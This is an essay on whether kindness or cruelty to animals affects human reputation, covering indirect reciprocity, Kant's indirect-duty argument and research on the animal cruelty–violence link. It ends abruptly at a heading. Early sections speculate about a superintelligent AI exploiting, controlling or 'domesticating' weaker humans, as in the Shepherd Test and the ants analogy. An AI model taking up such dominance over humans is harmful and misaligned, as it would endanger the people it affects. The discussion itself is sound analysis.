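# Whether cruelty or kindness to animals affects a person's reputation with other humans, and what this suggests about AI's treatment of humans

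## The question and the comparison with AI

People form opinions of one another partly from how they treat animals. Suppose a man learns that his girlfriend has been sleeping with someone else and, in a rage, beats her cat. His neighbours own no cat, and he has never harmed them. Many of them will think worse of him all the same, and some will trust him less with things that have nothing to do with cats, such as a child or a spare key. Tannenbaum, Uhlmann and Diermeier (2011), in *Moral signals, public outrage, and immaterial harms*, put this story to volunteers, who rated the man's character worse than that of a man who beat the girlfriend herself. (The questions concerned things like sadism and normal human feelings. Nobody asked about spare keys, so the loss of trust is a plausible extension of the result.)

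The cat cannot punish the man for what he did, so any punishment has to come from other people. Some people who think about advanced AI have wondered whether the same mechanism could one day protect humans, who might by then be the weaker party. That depends on how the mechanism works among people and how much of it would carry over to AI.

### Reputation and indirect reciprocity

An agent's reputation is what others believe about it from its past conduct and use when deciding how to treat it. This excludes the many opinions people hold about each other but never act on. *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation* (Giardini, Balliet and colleagues, 2021) describes two main ways people form such beliefs. They watch each other, and they gossip, which in this literature means exchanging information about third parties. An observer is anyone who learns of the treatment in either way without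 having done it or suffered it. Neighbours who only hear about it therefore count as observers.

In direct reciprocity, Ann helps Ben and Ben later helps Ann. In indirect reciprocity, third parties help or shun someone because of how that person treated somebody else. For example, Carol might help Ann after learning that Ann helped Ben, or shun her after learning that she refused to help him. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski, 2016) begins with a remark by David Haig of Harvard: "For direct reciprocity you need a face, for indirect reciprocity you need a name."

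Researchers usually study this with the donation game, the model described in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*. A donor decides whether to give up something small to benefit someone else, while others watch and revise the donor's reputation. In the version by the theorists Nowak and Sigmund, each player has an "image score" that goes up a point for each act of help and down a point for each refusal, and players help only those whose score is positive. Milinski and Wedekind had Swiss students play the game under pseudonyms, in eight groups of ten, for six rounds. A gift cost the donor 2 francs and gave the recipient 4, and recipients could not repay their donors directly. In seven of the eight groups, the recipients who got money had, on average, a better record of giving than those who got none.

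The recipients in this game are other players, who act as donors in other pairings, which an animal never does. Milinski argues that any help that requires a sacrifice adds to the same reputation, whether it is helping group mates or giving money for refugees, and so he calls reputation a universal currency. The donation game does not show whether decency to animals also adds to that reputation, or whether cruelty to them reduces it.

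### What is special about animals

Animals cannot repay kindness or testify about how they were treated. They can retaliate in the moment, as when a cat scratches, but people do not treat them well out of fear of later retaliation.

The first two of these inabilities make conduct towards animals informative. Observers know that people manage the impressions they make, and Giardini and colleagues point out that observers discount a good deed when they suspect the doer of wanting to influence them. Kindness to a stray dog is less open to that suspicion than kindness to someone who can return the favour, although the dog's benefactor may still be trying to impress onlookers. Cruelty to an animal is informative too, because it shows how a person acts when the victim has no power over them, and an observer may one day be in the victim's position.

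Conduct of this sort is a signal from which observers infer a trait they cannot see directly. Tannenbaum and colleagues trace the idea to David Hume, who thought blame was a reaction to behaviour that indicates bad character. On this view, the neighbours are mainly judging the man's character rather than the damage to the cat.

Animals' inability to testify has the opposite effect. A person who has been wronged can complain to everyone he knows, and they pass it on. Cruelty to an animal becomes known only if somebody happens to see it or it leaves evidence. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *The Animals Issue*, allows that animals sometimes make private suffering public without meaning to, as when teenagers set fire to a cat in a garage and its screams bring the neighbours. But much cruelty to animals must still go undiscovered.

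The cat-beating case isn't a pure example, since the cat belonged to the girlfriend and hurting it was also a way of hurting her. Pets generally have this problem because their owners can complain and, to some extent, retaliate on their behalf.

### Humans in the animals' place

The comparison with AI puts humans where the animals were. Humans can do roughly what they like with animals, and an AI far more capable than any human might be able to do roughly what it liked with humans. Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025), in *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*, take human dealings with animals as a model for how such an AI might deal with weaker agents. They propose a "Shepherd Test", so far only a concept, which scores an AI from 0 to 1 on four things:

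- how far it uses weaker agents for its own goals
- how far it controls what they do
- how much care it gives them without any direct benefit to itself
- how highly it ranks its own survival

To pass, the AI must score well above one half on use, control and self-preservation, while its score for care must fall between a lower and an upper limit. A farmer could fit this description. That seems hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that an AI which passed would recognise the danger of "domesticating" humans and avoid it. The paper does acknowledge that the same people love their pets and eat livestock, so anyone who hopes that AIs will treat humans as humans treat animals should first specify which animals they mean.

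In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines AI standing to humans as humans stand to ants, and asks what guidance ants could usefully have given to humans who were bound to serve them. He does not discuss reputation, and he warns that the analogy is imperfect, since evolution produced both humans and ants, whereas humans would have made the AI. His choice of animal matters for reputation, though, because a man who beats a dog may lose friends over it, while hardly anyone loses a friend for destroying an ant hill. If AIs regarded humans as most people regard ants, an AI could mistreat humans without damaging its reputation among other AIs.

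In the hopeful argument, several powerful AIs need things from one another, such as trade, kept agreements, or being left alone. Each therefore has reason to find out whether the others would exploit a partner who became weak. How an AI treated humans, who could neither reward nor punish it, would be evidence of this. An AI that mistreated them would lose standing with the rest, and an AI that foresaw this would refrain. The argument doesn't strictly require other AIs to be present already, because an AI that thought it might one day meet something stronger would have a similar reason to avoid mistreating humans.

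The argument is attractive mainly because it doesn't depend on the AI being fond of humans or on humans being able to defend themselves. But it requires reputation to work among AIs somewhat as it does among people, which critics doubt. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, grants that a reputation for keeping promises is useful to humans who will deal with each other again, but treats the human sense of honour as a quirk of human evolution.

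### The five steps

For the hope to come true, five things have to happen.

1. Observers learn how the agent treated the weaker party.
2. They count the treatment as wrong.
3. They infer something about the agent's character.
4. They act on the inference, for instance by withholding help or refusing to deal.
5. The prospect of all this restrains the agent beforehand.

This is a longer version of a sequence that Giardini and colleagues find in theories of reputation generally, in which agents monitor what others do, evaluate it, and make their own cooperation depend on the evaluation. Spelling out the steps is useful because each can fail while the others hold. It also helps readers avoid overestimating the argument's chances. Someone who gave each of the five steps an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier steps hold, should give the whole argument about a 33 per cent chance.

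*Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms* makes explicit that indirect reciprocity can work only if an agent's future partners learn whether it behaved well or badly. Many formal models simply assume that they do, although learning this is harder than it sounds. The paper also notes that what counts as good or bad behaviour depends largely on culture. So even if everyone could see inside a slaughterhouse, its owner's reputation wouldn't suffer among people who see nothing wrong with slaughter.

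In the donation game, a player who has refused other players may well refuse the next one too, so a count of past choices is a reasonable guide. To infer someone's character from how they treat a cat, an observer also needs some reason to think that it bears on how they treat people. For that, Carruthers says, there must be roughly a single vice of cruelty that people can display towards either. He finds this plausible in Western culture, where people treat pets as members of the family and teach children not to be cruel by telling them to leave the cat's whiskers alone, but he doubts that it is part of human nature. In a culture without these habits, he thinks, someone who slowly strangles a dog because people believe it improves the meat displays no cruelty at all. If he is right that the connection depends on culture even among humans, we would want a separate argument for expecting it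 among AIs.

Observers act on what they infer in the laboratory, as the Swiss students did, but there is less evidence that they do so outside it. *Helping in humans and other animals* describes the lack of real-world evidence as a fundamental concern about indirect reciprocity. It criticizes a key study for showing only that people were concerned about their reputations, not that others voluntarily rewarded people with good reputations.

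There is better evidence that people behave differently when they expect others to learn what they did. Much of it comes from public goods games, in which players can put money into a common pot, the experimenter multiplies it, and everyone gets an equal share whether or not they contributed, so a selfish player would contribute nothing. Milinski describes one such experiment in which each player had two pseudonyms, only one of which carried over into a second game where others could reward them. Players contributed much more under the name that carried over. In *Shame and honour drive cooperation*, Jacquet, Hauert and colleagues (2011) told groups of six that after ten rounds they would expose the two least generous players to the rest, and donations were roughly 50 per cent higher than in the control groups. Promising to reveal the two most generous players had about the same effect.

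These experiments used money and human volunteers, and no animals took part. In the experiment with two names, the same people behaved worse when they knew their choices would not affect their reputation, so this kind of restraint depends largely on having an audience.

For an agent that weighs only its own gains and losses, the last step is a comparison. Let *G* be what it gains by mistreating the weaker party, *p* the chance that observers find out, and *L* what it loses if they do. It refrains when *p* × *L* is greater than *G*. *L* depends on the middle steps. If observers see nothing wrong, draw no conclusion about the agent's character, or draw one but keep dealing with the agent as before, then *L* is zero, however many were watching. Even when every step holds to some degree, a large enough *G* will exceed *p* × *L*.

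### Three claims about cruelty

People who write about cruelty to animals often conflate three claims. The first is that cruelty changes character, so that a person who hurts animals grows harder towards people, as Kant argued. The second is that cruelty reveals a hardness the person already had. The third is that cruelty damages reputation, which concerns what other people come to believe and do. Carruthers combines the first two when he writes of the qualities that an action would "display and encourage". The three claims are often true together, but any of them can be true without the others.

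Carruthers describes a case of cruelty that can't affect a person's reputation, because nobody will ever learn of it. Astrid, a rich woman tired of life on Earth, leaves the solar system for good in a rocket, with a cat and no radio. Out of boredom, she starts using the cat as a dartboard. Carruthers takes this to show that she is cruel, and he may well be right.

An act can also change a person's character without revealing it. A farmer's son might cry the first time his father orders him to drown a litter of kittens. By the tenth litter, he might feel nothing and have begun to feel little about other things too. The first drowning would reveal little about his character because he was following orders.

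A vet who puts down an injured dog at the roadside could lose half his clients if a passer-by mistakes this for cruelty and tells the whole village. His reputation would suffer just as much as if he had been cruel.

The AI argument requires the claim about reputation, because only that claim of the three gives an agent a reason to hold back for fear of what others will do. It depends less directly on the other two. Observers who shun a cruel agent expect it to be bad to deal with, and they are right to expect this if cruelty either reveals such agents or produces them. A partner who was always callous is about as dangerous as one who became callous through practice. If cruelty neither reveals nor produces bad partners, people could still believe for a long time that it does, since they have kept beliefs about one another that had less basis, but AIs with good records of who did what might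 drop the belief.

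## Kant's argument that cruelty to animals damages character

The best-known argument that cruelty to animals changes the person who commits it comes from the eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant. He made it in his lectures on ethics, which survive only as students' notes, and then more carefully in the Doctrine of Virtue (1797), the second part of his *Metaphysics of Morals*. Kant was mainly interested in what cruelty does to the cruel person. The part that bears on reputation is a remark in the lectures about what other people can learn from the cruelty.

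The general idea is older than Kant. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas explained the Bible's rules against cruelty to animals partly as a way of keeping people from becoming cruel to each other. John Locke, in *Some Thoughts Concerning Education* (1693), wanted parents to stop children from tormenting small creatures because he thought children who enjoyed it would have less compassion for people.

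William Hogarth told the same story in four engravings, *The Four Stages of Cruelty* (1751). Tom Nero tortures small animals for fun, later beats a horse to death, and then murders his pregnant lover. In the last print he has been hanged and anatomists are dissecting his corpse. DRZE's *Brutalisation Argument*, a page from a German reference centre for bioethics, illustrates the argument in its title with the engravings and describes it as the basis of early animal protection laws. Kant thought the engravings were a good lesson for children, but he or his note-taker remembered them loosely. In the notes, the middle stage is a grown man running over a child with his cart, whereas in Hogarth's print Tom is beating the horse.

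### The argument step by step

Sections 16 and 17 of the Doctrine of Virtue contain an argument that goes roughly like this.

1. One can have a duty to someone only if that someone's will can morally constrain one's own.
2. Only persons have wills of this kind.
3. Animals are not persons, so nobody has duties to animals.
4. Cruelty to animals dulls a person's sympathy with their suffering, and this gradually destroys a natural disposition that helps him to treat people morally.
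5. Everyone owes it to himself to preserve that disposition.
6. So everyone owes it to himself not to be cruel to animals.

Kant's first step is to base duties to others on their will rather than their need. He defines a duty to any subject as "moral constraint by that subject's will", a passage that Svoboda (2012) discusses in *Duties Regarding Nature*. Korsgaard (2004), in *Fellow Creatures*, explains what sort of will Kant had in mind. A frightened sheep is aware of the wolf as something to run from, while a frightened human is also aware that she is frightened and can ask whether that is a good reason to run. Anyone who can ask such questions can lay down principles for herself and for others, which Kant calls having a legislative will. A sheep cannot do this, so it cannot place anyone under a duty.

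Kant adds that a person to whom we owe a duty must be someone we can meet in experience. This presumably rules out duties to spirits. Alexander Baumgarten, whose textbooks Kant taught from, had written about duties to beings both above and below us.

Kant takes the third step because he thinks animals lack reason and self-consciousness. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, he says that beings without reason have only relative worth, as means, and calls them things. Broadie and Pybus (1974), in *Kant's Treatment of Animals*, conclude that on his view animals are things. Korsgaard describes an essay in which Kant imagines the first man telling a sheep that nature gave it its pelt for his use.

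Kant's first three steps alone would let people do whatever they liked to animals that belonged to nobody else. Only the fourth and fifth steps protect those animals. The fourth is the psychological claim that a person's cruelty to animals "dulls his shared feeling of their suffering". Kant makes a parallel claim that people who wantonly destroy plants or beautiful crystals weaken their ability to love something they have no use for, but he considers cruelty to animals much more serious.

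The practical rules he draws from this are stricter than his premises might suggest. People may kill animals, but quickly and without pain, and never for sport. They may put them to work, but not beyond their strength. They may not perform agonising experiments for the sake of mere speculation when they could reach the same end without them. An old horse or dog that has served for years has earned its owner's gratitude, "just as if they were members of the household". (Korsgaard asks in a footnote why Kant says only "as if".)

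### Duties about animals and duties to animals

People who follow these rules will naturally think that they owe it to the horse to treat it well. Kant thinks this is a mistake, which he calls an amphiboly. Here that means confusing a duty *regarding* an animal with a duty *to* it. If I promise my neighbour to feed her goldfish while she is away, my duty is about the goldfish, but I owe it to her, and only she could release me from it. In Kant's argument, the person owes the duty to himself, which makes it easier to overlook whom it is owed to.

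A duty of this sort is indirect, meaning that it concerns animals but people owe it to human beings, chiefly to themselves. Svoboda defines the term more formally, saying that someone has an indirect duty regarding X when a direct duty to Y requires something that concerns X.

Kant argues in his *Lectures on Ethics* that hurting a dog affects a person's feelings for people because animals are analogues of humanity. They do things that resemble what people do, and from similar sources. On this view, a dog that has served its master faithfully resembles a loyal servant and deserves a similar reward. A man who shoots the dog when it can no longer work does not fail in a duty to it, "for the dog cannot judge", but he damages a humanity in himself that he ought to show to people. The resemblance also helps to explain the amphiboly. Camenzind (2021) points out in *Kantian Ethics and the Animal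 Turn* that animals are like us in so many respects that we easily mistake a duty that concerns them for one they impose on us.

The two versions of the argument differ on to whom the duty is owed. In the lectures, duties about animals are indirect duties to mankind, while in the Doctrine of Virtue each person owes them to himself. Carruthers's example of Astrid, who throws darts at her cat in a rocket that will never return to Earth, shows why this difference might matter. Because she will never deal with another human being again, it is hard to see how she could fail mankind by growing callous, though she could still fail herself. Even her duty to herself is somewhat doubtful, because Kant says the disposition she is destroying is important for its usefulness in relations with other people.

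### Hardening a heart and judging one

In the lectures, Kant makes two claims in adjacent sentences, and readers can easily take them for one. In Louis Infield's 1930 translation, Kant says that a man who is cruel to animals "becomes hard also in his dealings with men". He then says, "We can judge the heart of a man by his treatment of animals."

When Kant says a cruel person "becomes hard", he is making a causal claim, that cruelty changes character. In the sentence about judging the heart, he is making an evidential claim, that cruelty reveals character. Even if Kant was right about the hardening, it might not help an observer much. If hardening took twenty years, for instance, most of the cruel people the observer met might not have hardened yet.

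Infield's wording may make the first sentence look more causal than it was. In Peter Heath's later translation, which Svoboda quotes in *A Reconsideration of Indirect Duties Regarding Non-Human Organisms*, the cruel person is "also no less hardened towards men", which leaves open what hardened him. The difference may come from the students' notes as much as from the translators. Camenzind warns against literal readings of notes that Kant never authorised, though he finds that the surviving sets agree closely on animals. In any case, Kant certainly thought that cruelty to animals hardens people towards other humans. Just before this sentence, in both translations, he tells people to practise kindness to animals so as not to extinguish their own humane feelings.

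Two more remarks in the lectures treat a person's conduct toward animals as evidence of his character. Kant says that a master who turns out his donkey or dog because it can no longer earn its keep shows a small mind. He also tells his students that in England butchers and doctors do not sit on juries, because the sight of death has hardened them. Locke had mentioned the same supposed rule about butchers. This is the closest Kant comes to discussing reputation, since other people keep someone out of a position of trust because of what he does to animals. But the rule is based on a man's trade, not on how he behaves in it, so it would exclude even a butcher who killed every animal as gently as Kant required.

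The example also raises a problem for Kant, who allows slaughter but forbids cruelty. If ordinary slaughter hardens people enough to make them bad jurors, then his argument against cruelty also applies to slaughter, or at least to doing it for a living.

Judging a man's heart can mislead an observer about how he will treat people. A few pages later, Kant distinguishes a kind heart, which agrees with morality by instinct, from virtue, which means acting on principle. In the *Groundwork* he describes a man who is cold by temperament to others' suffering but helps them from duty, and he ranks this man's worth above that of people who help because they feel like it. A neighbour who saw how little this man minded a dog's pain would probably decide not to rely on him, and she would be wrong. Such men may be rare enough that judging people this way works most of the time, but Kant doesn't estimate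 how common they are.

### Whether animals are only practice material

Arthur Schopenhauer objected in 1840 that, in Kant's view, people should pity animals only as practice for pitying humans. The charge has some basis in Kant's lectures, where he says that tender feelings towards animals develop humane feelings towards mankind.

A defender can reply that the practice works only if the pity is real. Someone who strokes a dog while thinking only of the people who will benefit isn't exercising sympathy. Kant seems to have understood this. He told his students that the more people observe animals, the more they love them, and he praised the philosopher Leibniz for putting a worm back on its leaf after studying it. Kant's humane person does care about the worm, though Kant denies that he owes the worm this care.

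Baranzke, in *Does Beast Suffering Count for Kant*, adds that the published argument relies on perfect duties to oneself, which Kant connects with human dignity. Perfect duties strictly demand or forbid particular acts. If this is right, a cruel man violates a duty to himself even if he goes on to treat people impeccably. Camenzind accepts that this forbids torturing an animal even where no third party would be worse off. But he insists that, on Kant's view, the agony of a cat burned alive has no moral weight of its own and matters only through its connection with the wrong the person does to himself. I think Schopenhauer's complaint still applies to this version of the argument, and many people will find it decisive as a matter of ethics. It is less damaging to the evidential claim, because neighbours can learn something about a person who burns a cat, whatever makes the act wrong.

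### Whether cruelty spills over

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick doubted that killing animals would make someone more dangerous to people if that person thought it acceptable to do anything to an animal and always kept the line between animals and persons clearly in mind. He asked whether butchers commit more murders than other people who have knives around, and whether someone who enjoys hitting a baseball is more likely to hit someone's head.

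The baseball is a poor comparison because a ball shows no sign of pain. A dog yelps and cowers much as a child might, and anyone who tortures dogs has to get used to ignoring that. Keeping in mind the line between animals and people may control the torturer's beliefs without controlling his feelings.

Still, people can be numb in one setting and sensitive in another. A surgeon who cuts calmly all day can be upset by her daughter's grazed knee. Svoboda cites the philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau's point that someone could severely harm animals and remain very sensitive to human suffering. Studies of violent offenders and slaughterhouse workers provide some evidence about how often this happens.

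Kant's argument faces a further difficulty even if numbness to animals' suffering does spread to people. His cold benefactor fulfils his duties to people without any sympathy, so a man whose sympathy has worn away could do the same. "Don't be cruel to animals" then looks like sensible advice, similar to telling a drinker to stay out of bars. Svoboda objects that on this reading Kant could call beating a dog to death with a shovel risky but not impermissible, yet Kant plainly forbids such acts.

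Svoboda solves this by deriving the prohibition from the duty to increase one's own moral perfection by cultivating virtues. He assumes that anyone who knowingly causes unnecessary harm to an animal or plant erodes a virtue or develops a vice. Harm is unnecessary if its purpose is trivial, or if some reasonable and less harmful means would serve as well. Someone who does such harm works against an aim he is obliged to have, so he acts wrongly even if no human ever suffers for it. Self-perfection is an imperfect duty, which normally leaves people some choice about how to fulfil it, but Svoboda argues that this choice doesn't extend to acts that defeat the aim.

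The claim that unnecessary harm erodes virtue still needs support. If it is a psychological claim, Nozick can again ask for evidence. It might instead be true by definition, because a readiness to hurt animals for no reason is itself a vice. Nozick's request for evidence would then not apply, but the claim would not help a neighbour predict how the man will treat her children, which is what she wants to know.

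Camenzind grants that objections to Kant's doubtful psychology apply only to the lectures. This seems too generous, since Kant also claims in section 17 of the Doctrine of Virtue that cruelty dulls feeling.

### Whether animals have claims after all

Two prominent Kantians have tried to repair the argument at an earlier step. Svoboda reports that one of them, Allen Wood, rejects Kant's assumption that we must respect rational nature only in beings who actually have it. Wood thinks we should also respect fragments and traces of rationality, and the conditions that make it possible, and animals have some of these. This seems to imply that an animal with hardly any trace of reason would get hardly any protection, however much it can suffer.

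Korsgaard's revision avoids this. She agrees that animals cannot legislate, but thinks Kant drew the wrong conclusion from it. His own political theory includes "passive citizens", such as women, children and house servants, who have no vote but whose rights the law protects. Korsgaard imagines a state where only men can vote, and they pass a law guaranteeing everyone free speech. A woman there had no part in making the law, but if a man tries to silence her, she has a claim on him under a law whose authority he accepts. In the same way, an animal could have claims under moral laws it had no part in making, if rational beings had reason to make laws that cover it.

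She argues that they do. People demand not to be tortured or hunted, partly because such treatment would harm their animal nature. In making that demand, they treat the good of a creature that can fare well or badly as worth protecting, and other animals are such creatures too.

A more orthodox Kantian might answer that we owe respect to a person's *choice* not to suffer, and that a sheep makes no such choice. Korsgaard replies that this ignores what the choice expresses, which is that the person values herself as a being that can feel pain.

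If she is right, cruelty wrongs the animal directly, and we can condemn it without showing that it hardens anyone. Observers who agreed with her would also have a different reason to think worse of a cruel man. He would have ignored an animal's legitimate claim because the animal could not enforce it, and they might wonder whether he would treat their claims the same way.

Other Kantians think Kant's original argument needs no such repairs. Geismann, in *Kants Moralphilosophie und die Pflichten in Ansehung der Tiere*, holds that humans have real duties regarding animals, but only because humans are moral subjects. Camenzind describes several defenders who stress how much Kant's rules would achieve in practice. Lara Denis points out that the rules cover even insects, and Matthew Altman argues that their implications are compatible with modern theories of animal rights and welfare. *Kantian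 duties towards nature* (2006) questions the intuition behind much of the criticism, arguing that critics assume their moral intuitions are sound and require the theory to fit them.

Camenzind himself is unconvinced. Tom Regan's theory of animal rights rules out even painless slaughter, which Kant permits. Utilitarians would weigh an animal's suffering in an experiment against the benefit to people, whereas Kant asks only whether the purpose is good and whether the experimenter has kept the harm to a minimum. If an experiment passes both tests, the remaining pain doesn't count against it, however severe. Camenzind also thinks Kant's argument about mutual obligation applies only to relations among autonomous beings, so it doesn't show that animals are mere means, just as children's lack of a vote doesn't show that children are.

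### One sympathy or two

In section 17, Kant argues that cruelty dulls a man's feeling for the suffering of animals "and so" weakens a disposition that helps him to treat people well. This follows only if the same faculty is at work in both cases, or if two faculties are so closely connected that damage to one also damages the other. If sympathy for animals were independent of sympathy for people, a carter could be cruel to his horses until he felt nothing for them and still sympathize with his family as much as before.

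Kant expects us to use the same faculty of sympathy for animals and people because animals resemble us. If sympathy responds to signs of suffering wherever they appear, it should be hard to learn to ignore a dog's cries without also becoming less sensitive to people's. Cruelty to a dog should then harden a person more than cruelty to a crab, whose distress looks much less like ours. Kant doesn't draw this conclusion, but his argument seems to imply it.

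Cruelty to animals can be evidence of a lack of sympathy for people even if the two kinds of sympathy are separate. A boy whose father taught him to kick dogs and to hit his sisters might have two separate sympathies, both stunted, and his neighbours would still be right to take his lack of sympathy for dogs as a sign that he lacks it for people. They would be relying on a fact about how boys grow up. An AI system does not grow up in that way, and we cannot tell from Kant's argument whether it has anything like a single faculty of sympathy.

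## Research on the link between animal cruelty and violence against people

Kant expected people who were cruel to animals to become hard towards other people, but he had no data to support this. The French physician Philippe Pinel noted a connection between animal cruelty and violence against people in 1809, and researchers have been trying to measure it since the 1960s. They call the statistical association the Link. *Bibliography of The LINK between Animal Abuse, Domestic Violence, Child Abuse* (Arkow, 2025) sorts their work under headings that include bullying, elder abuse and slaughterhouses.

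Few of these sources dispute that there is some association between animal cruelty and violence against people. *Five years of veterinary forensic necropsies in the Netherlands* calls the association consistent. VIN's *The Link*, a talk for vets, says it is no stronger than the association between animal cruelty and property crime, self-harm or poverty. The main disagreement is about what causes it.

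### Two explanations

According to the graduation hypothesis, people start by hurting animals, and this leads them to hurt humans. According to the general deviance hypothesis, cruelty to animals is one of many antisocial acts with common causes, not a step towards violence. For example, a man may kick his dog for the same reasons that he drinks, steals and gets into fights.

Longobardi and Badenes-Ribera's *The relationship between animal cruelty in children and adolescent and interpersonal violence* sets out the different predictions the two hypotheses make about the order of events and about non-violent crime. If people graduate from hurting animals to hurting humans, the cruelty to animals should come first, and it should predict assault better than it predicts burglary or drug offences. If general deviance is the better explanation, the cruelty could come before, during or after the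 violence, and people who hurt animals should commit more crimes of every kind.

Kant's causal claim is closer to the graduation hypothesis, since he thought cruelty to animals itself hardens people. But a man hardened this way might become a cold father or a callous employer without ever breaking the law, and research based on criminal records would miss him.

The Animal Legal Defense Fund's *Animal Cruelty's Link to Other Forms of Violence* (2024) rejects the popular graduation hypothesis as a general rule. It says most research instead treats cruelty as one of several antisocial behaviours, which a person may engage in at the same time or at different points in life. This is notable because the Fund campaigns for animals, and the hypothesis would let campaigners argue that stopping cruelty early prevents murders later.

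### Prisoners and patients

Much of the popular belief in this link goes back to a 1963 paper by the psychiatrist J. M. Macdonald, who studied 48 psychotic and 52 non-psychotic patients. According to *Was Jack the Ripper a Slaughterman?*, he found bed-wetting, fire-setting and childhood cruelty to animals among the most sadistic patients, and concluded that the three together could strongly predict homicidal behaviour. Bègue, Garcet and Weinberger (2025), in *Intentional Harm to Animals*, describe his patients as people who had threatened to kill someone. Most people who make such threats presumably never carry them out, so they were a weak basis for predicting murder.

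Later researchers asked prisoners about their childhoods and compared their answers with other people's. Frank Ascione reviewed this work in *Animal Abuse and Youth Violence* (OJJDP, 2001), a bulletin from the US Justice Department's juvenile justice office. The table gives some of the comparisons he reports.

| Researchers | Groups | Cruelty reported | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
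| Kellert and Felthous | Violent male prisoners; men outside prison | Substantial cruelty in childhood | 25% | 0% |
| Felthous and Yudowitz | Assaultive women offenders; other women offenders | Cruelty to animals | 36% | 0% |
| Miller and Knutson | Prisoners; psychology students | Killing a pet | 12% | 3.2% |
| Schiff, Louw and Ascione | Aggressive prisoners; other prisoners (South Africa) | Cruelty in childhood | 63.3% | 10.5% |
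| Youssef, Attia and Kamel | Violent youths; other youths (Egypt) | Often being cruel to animals | 9.6% | 2.05% |

The differences are all in the same direction, and some are large. But prisoners differ from psychology students in many ways besides their violence, including how they grew up. The South African comparison avoids some of this problem because both groups were in prison. All five comparisons relied largely on people's own accounts, and a man serving a long sentence may exaggerate his past to seem tough or play it down to seem reformed.

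According to estimates in the same bulletin, between one in four and nearly two in three violent adult offenders have a history of animal abuse. If the true figure is near the bottom of that range, most violent offenders have no such history. Cruelty is not confined to criminals either, since 14.3 per cent of the students in Miller and Knutson's study said they had killed a stray.

In 1987 Felthous and Kellert reviewed 15 studies of childhood cruelty to animals and later violence against people. Five found a link, and Felthous and Kellert blamed poor methods for the lack of one in the other ten. The five had tended to use direct interviews and look for repeated violence, whereas many of the others had relied on case notes or counted single violent acts. This explanation is reasonable, because case notes leave a lot out and a single violent act is weak evidence of how violent a person generally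 is. But Felthous and Kellert arrived at it after seeing which studies had found a link, and with only 15 studies it is easy to find some feature that those five share.

Trentham later found some support for this link in a survey of 257 inmates at a medium-security prison in the American South. Repeated cruelty to animals in childhood was the only statistically significant predictor of repeated violence to people in adulthood, while race, education and childhood residence were not significant predictors.

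Longobardi and Badenes-Ribera found 32 studies published between 1995 and July 2017 that met their criteria. Of these, 26 came from the United States, 18 used prison inmates, and 27 either questioned people at a single point in time or asked them about their past. The studies also weren't all independent, since six used the same 180 male inmates and four others shared a sample of 261.

They conclude that the research supports both hypotheses. For the graduation hypothesis, they cite findings that repeated cruelty, and in particular drowning animals or having sex with them, predicted adult violence. The papers on the two shared prison samples covered seven ways of hurting animals, from kicking to burning. When researchers test that many methods as predictors, using the same men in paper after paper, one or two are likely to be significant by chance, so the result about drowning needs to be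 repeated with new participants.

### The Massachusetts comparison

Arluke, Levin, Luke and Ascione used records rather than people's memories. In the files of the Massachusetts Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals, they found 153 people, 146 of them male, recorded for intentional physical cruelty, excluding neglect. They chose 153 people from the same neighbourhoods who matched the abusers in age, sex and social class but had no complaint of cruelty against them, and looked up everyone's criminal record.

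Animal People's *Animal /child abuse* (1997), a news report on an early version of the results, reported that 70 per cent of the abusers had committed other crimes and 38 per cent had committed violent ones. The abusers were about five times as likely as the comparison group to commit violent crimes, about four times as likely to commit property crimes, and about three times as likely to have a record for drug or disorderly conduct offences. In the full results, which the researchers published in 1999, all four differences were far too large to be explained by chance.

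The abusers were considerably more violent than their neighbours, and they were also more likely to be thieves and drug offenders. The ratio was somewhat higher for violence, so animal abuse could be specially connected to it. But the general deviance hypothesis predicts the large differences for other crimes.

The researchers also found that a person's recorded cruelty was no more likely to come before their violent offences than after them, which counts against the graduation hypothesis. According to the 1997 news report, the crimes against animals usually came first. The published analysis deserves more weight, although dates in official records are a poor guide to when people start doing things. If a man tortured cats at ten, assaulted someone at twenty and came to the society's attention for beating a dog at thirty, the violence would come first in his record.

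The 153 abusers may also be unusual. OJJDP says the authorities had prosecuted all of them, whereas Animal People reported that only 15 per cent of the alleged abuse reached court. Either way, someone had noticed and reported their cruelty. People who come to official attention for one thing are probably more likely to be noticed for others, so the comparison may overstate how much abusers in general differ from their neighbours. But some of the neighbours may have been cruel without anyone complaining, which would make the difference look smaller than it is.

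### Violence or crime in general

One half of the graduation hypothesis is the claim that cruelty to animals has a special connection with violence. In 2013 Glenn Walters tested this claim with a meta-analysis, which combines the numerical results of earlier studies. Across 14 studies, violent prisoners and patients were significantly more likely than non-violent ones to have a history of animal cruelty.

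Walters saw a problem with this apparent support for the graduation hypothesis. The violent and non-violent groups differed in other ways that the original researchers had not controlled for. If the violent men had also committed more crimes overall, for instance, they would have had more of every kind of misconduct in their past, including cruelty to animals.

Walters therefore ran a second analysis on a different set of five studies (Longobardi and Badenes-Ribera count four), comparing how closely cruelty correlated with violent and non-violent offending. In samples of men and in mixed samples, it correlated as strongly with non-violent offending as with violent offending. Walters concluded that the connection is not specific to violence, at least in males, and called the association with violent offending modest. Five studies is a small number, and Longobardi and Badenes-Ribera note that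 the results varied a lot.

Rice and Harris found a similar link among 208 men who had set fires and were later released from a maximum-security psychiatric facility. Childhood cruelty to animals, as recorded in the men's files, predicted both violent and non-violent reoffending, but not further fire-setting. The evidence was statistically stronger for violence. All these men had already done something serious enough to be held there, so we can learn little from them about a boy who has hurt a cat and done nothing else.

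Arrests in Chicago are stronger evidence against a special link between animal cruelty and violence. Faunalytics' *Animal Crime Demographics* summarises a study of people charged there with crimes against animals. Any other charges they faced at the same time were mostly for drugs or other non-violent offences. Violent offenders were no more likely than non-violent ones to have committed serious cruelty. But most of the animal charges were for abuse or for neglecting an owner's duties, and 92 per cent of all the animal crimes were misdemeanours. People who neglect animals may have little in common with those who deliberately hurt them.

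### Which comes first

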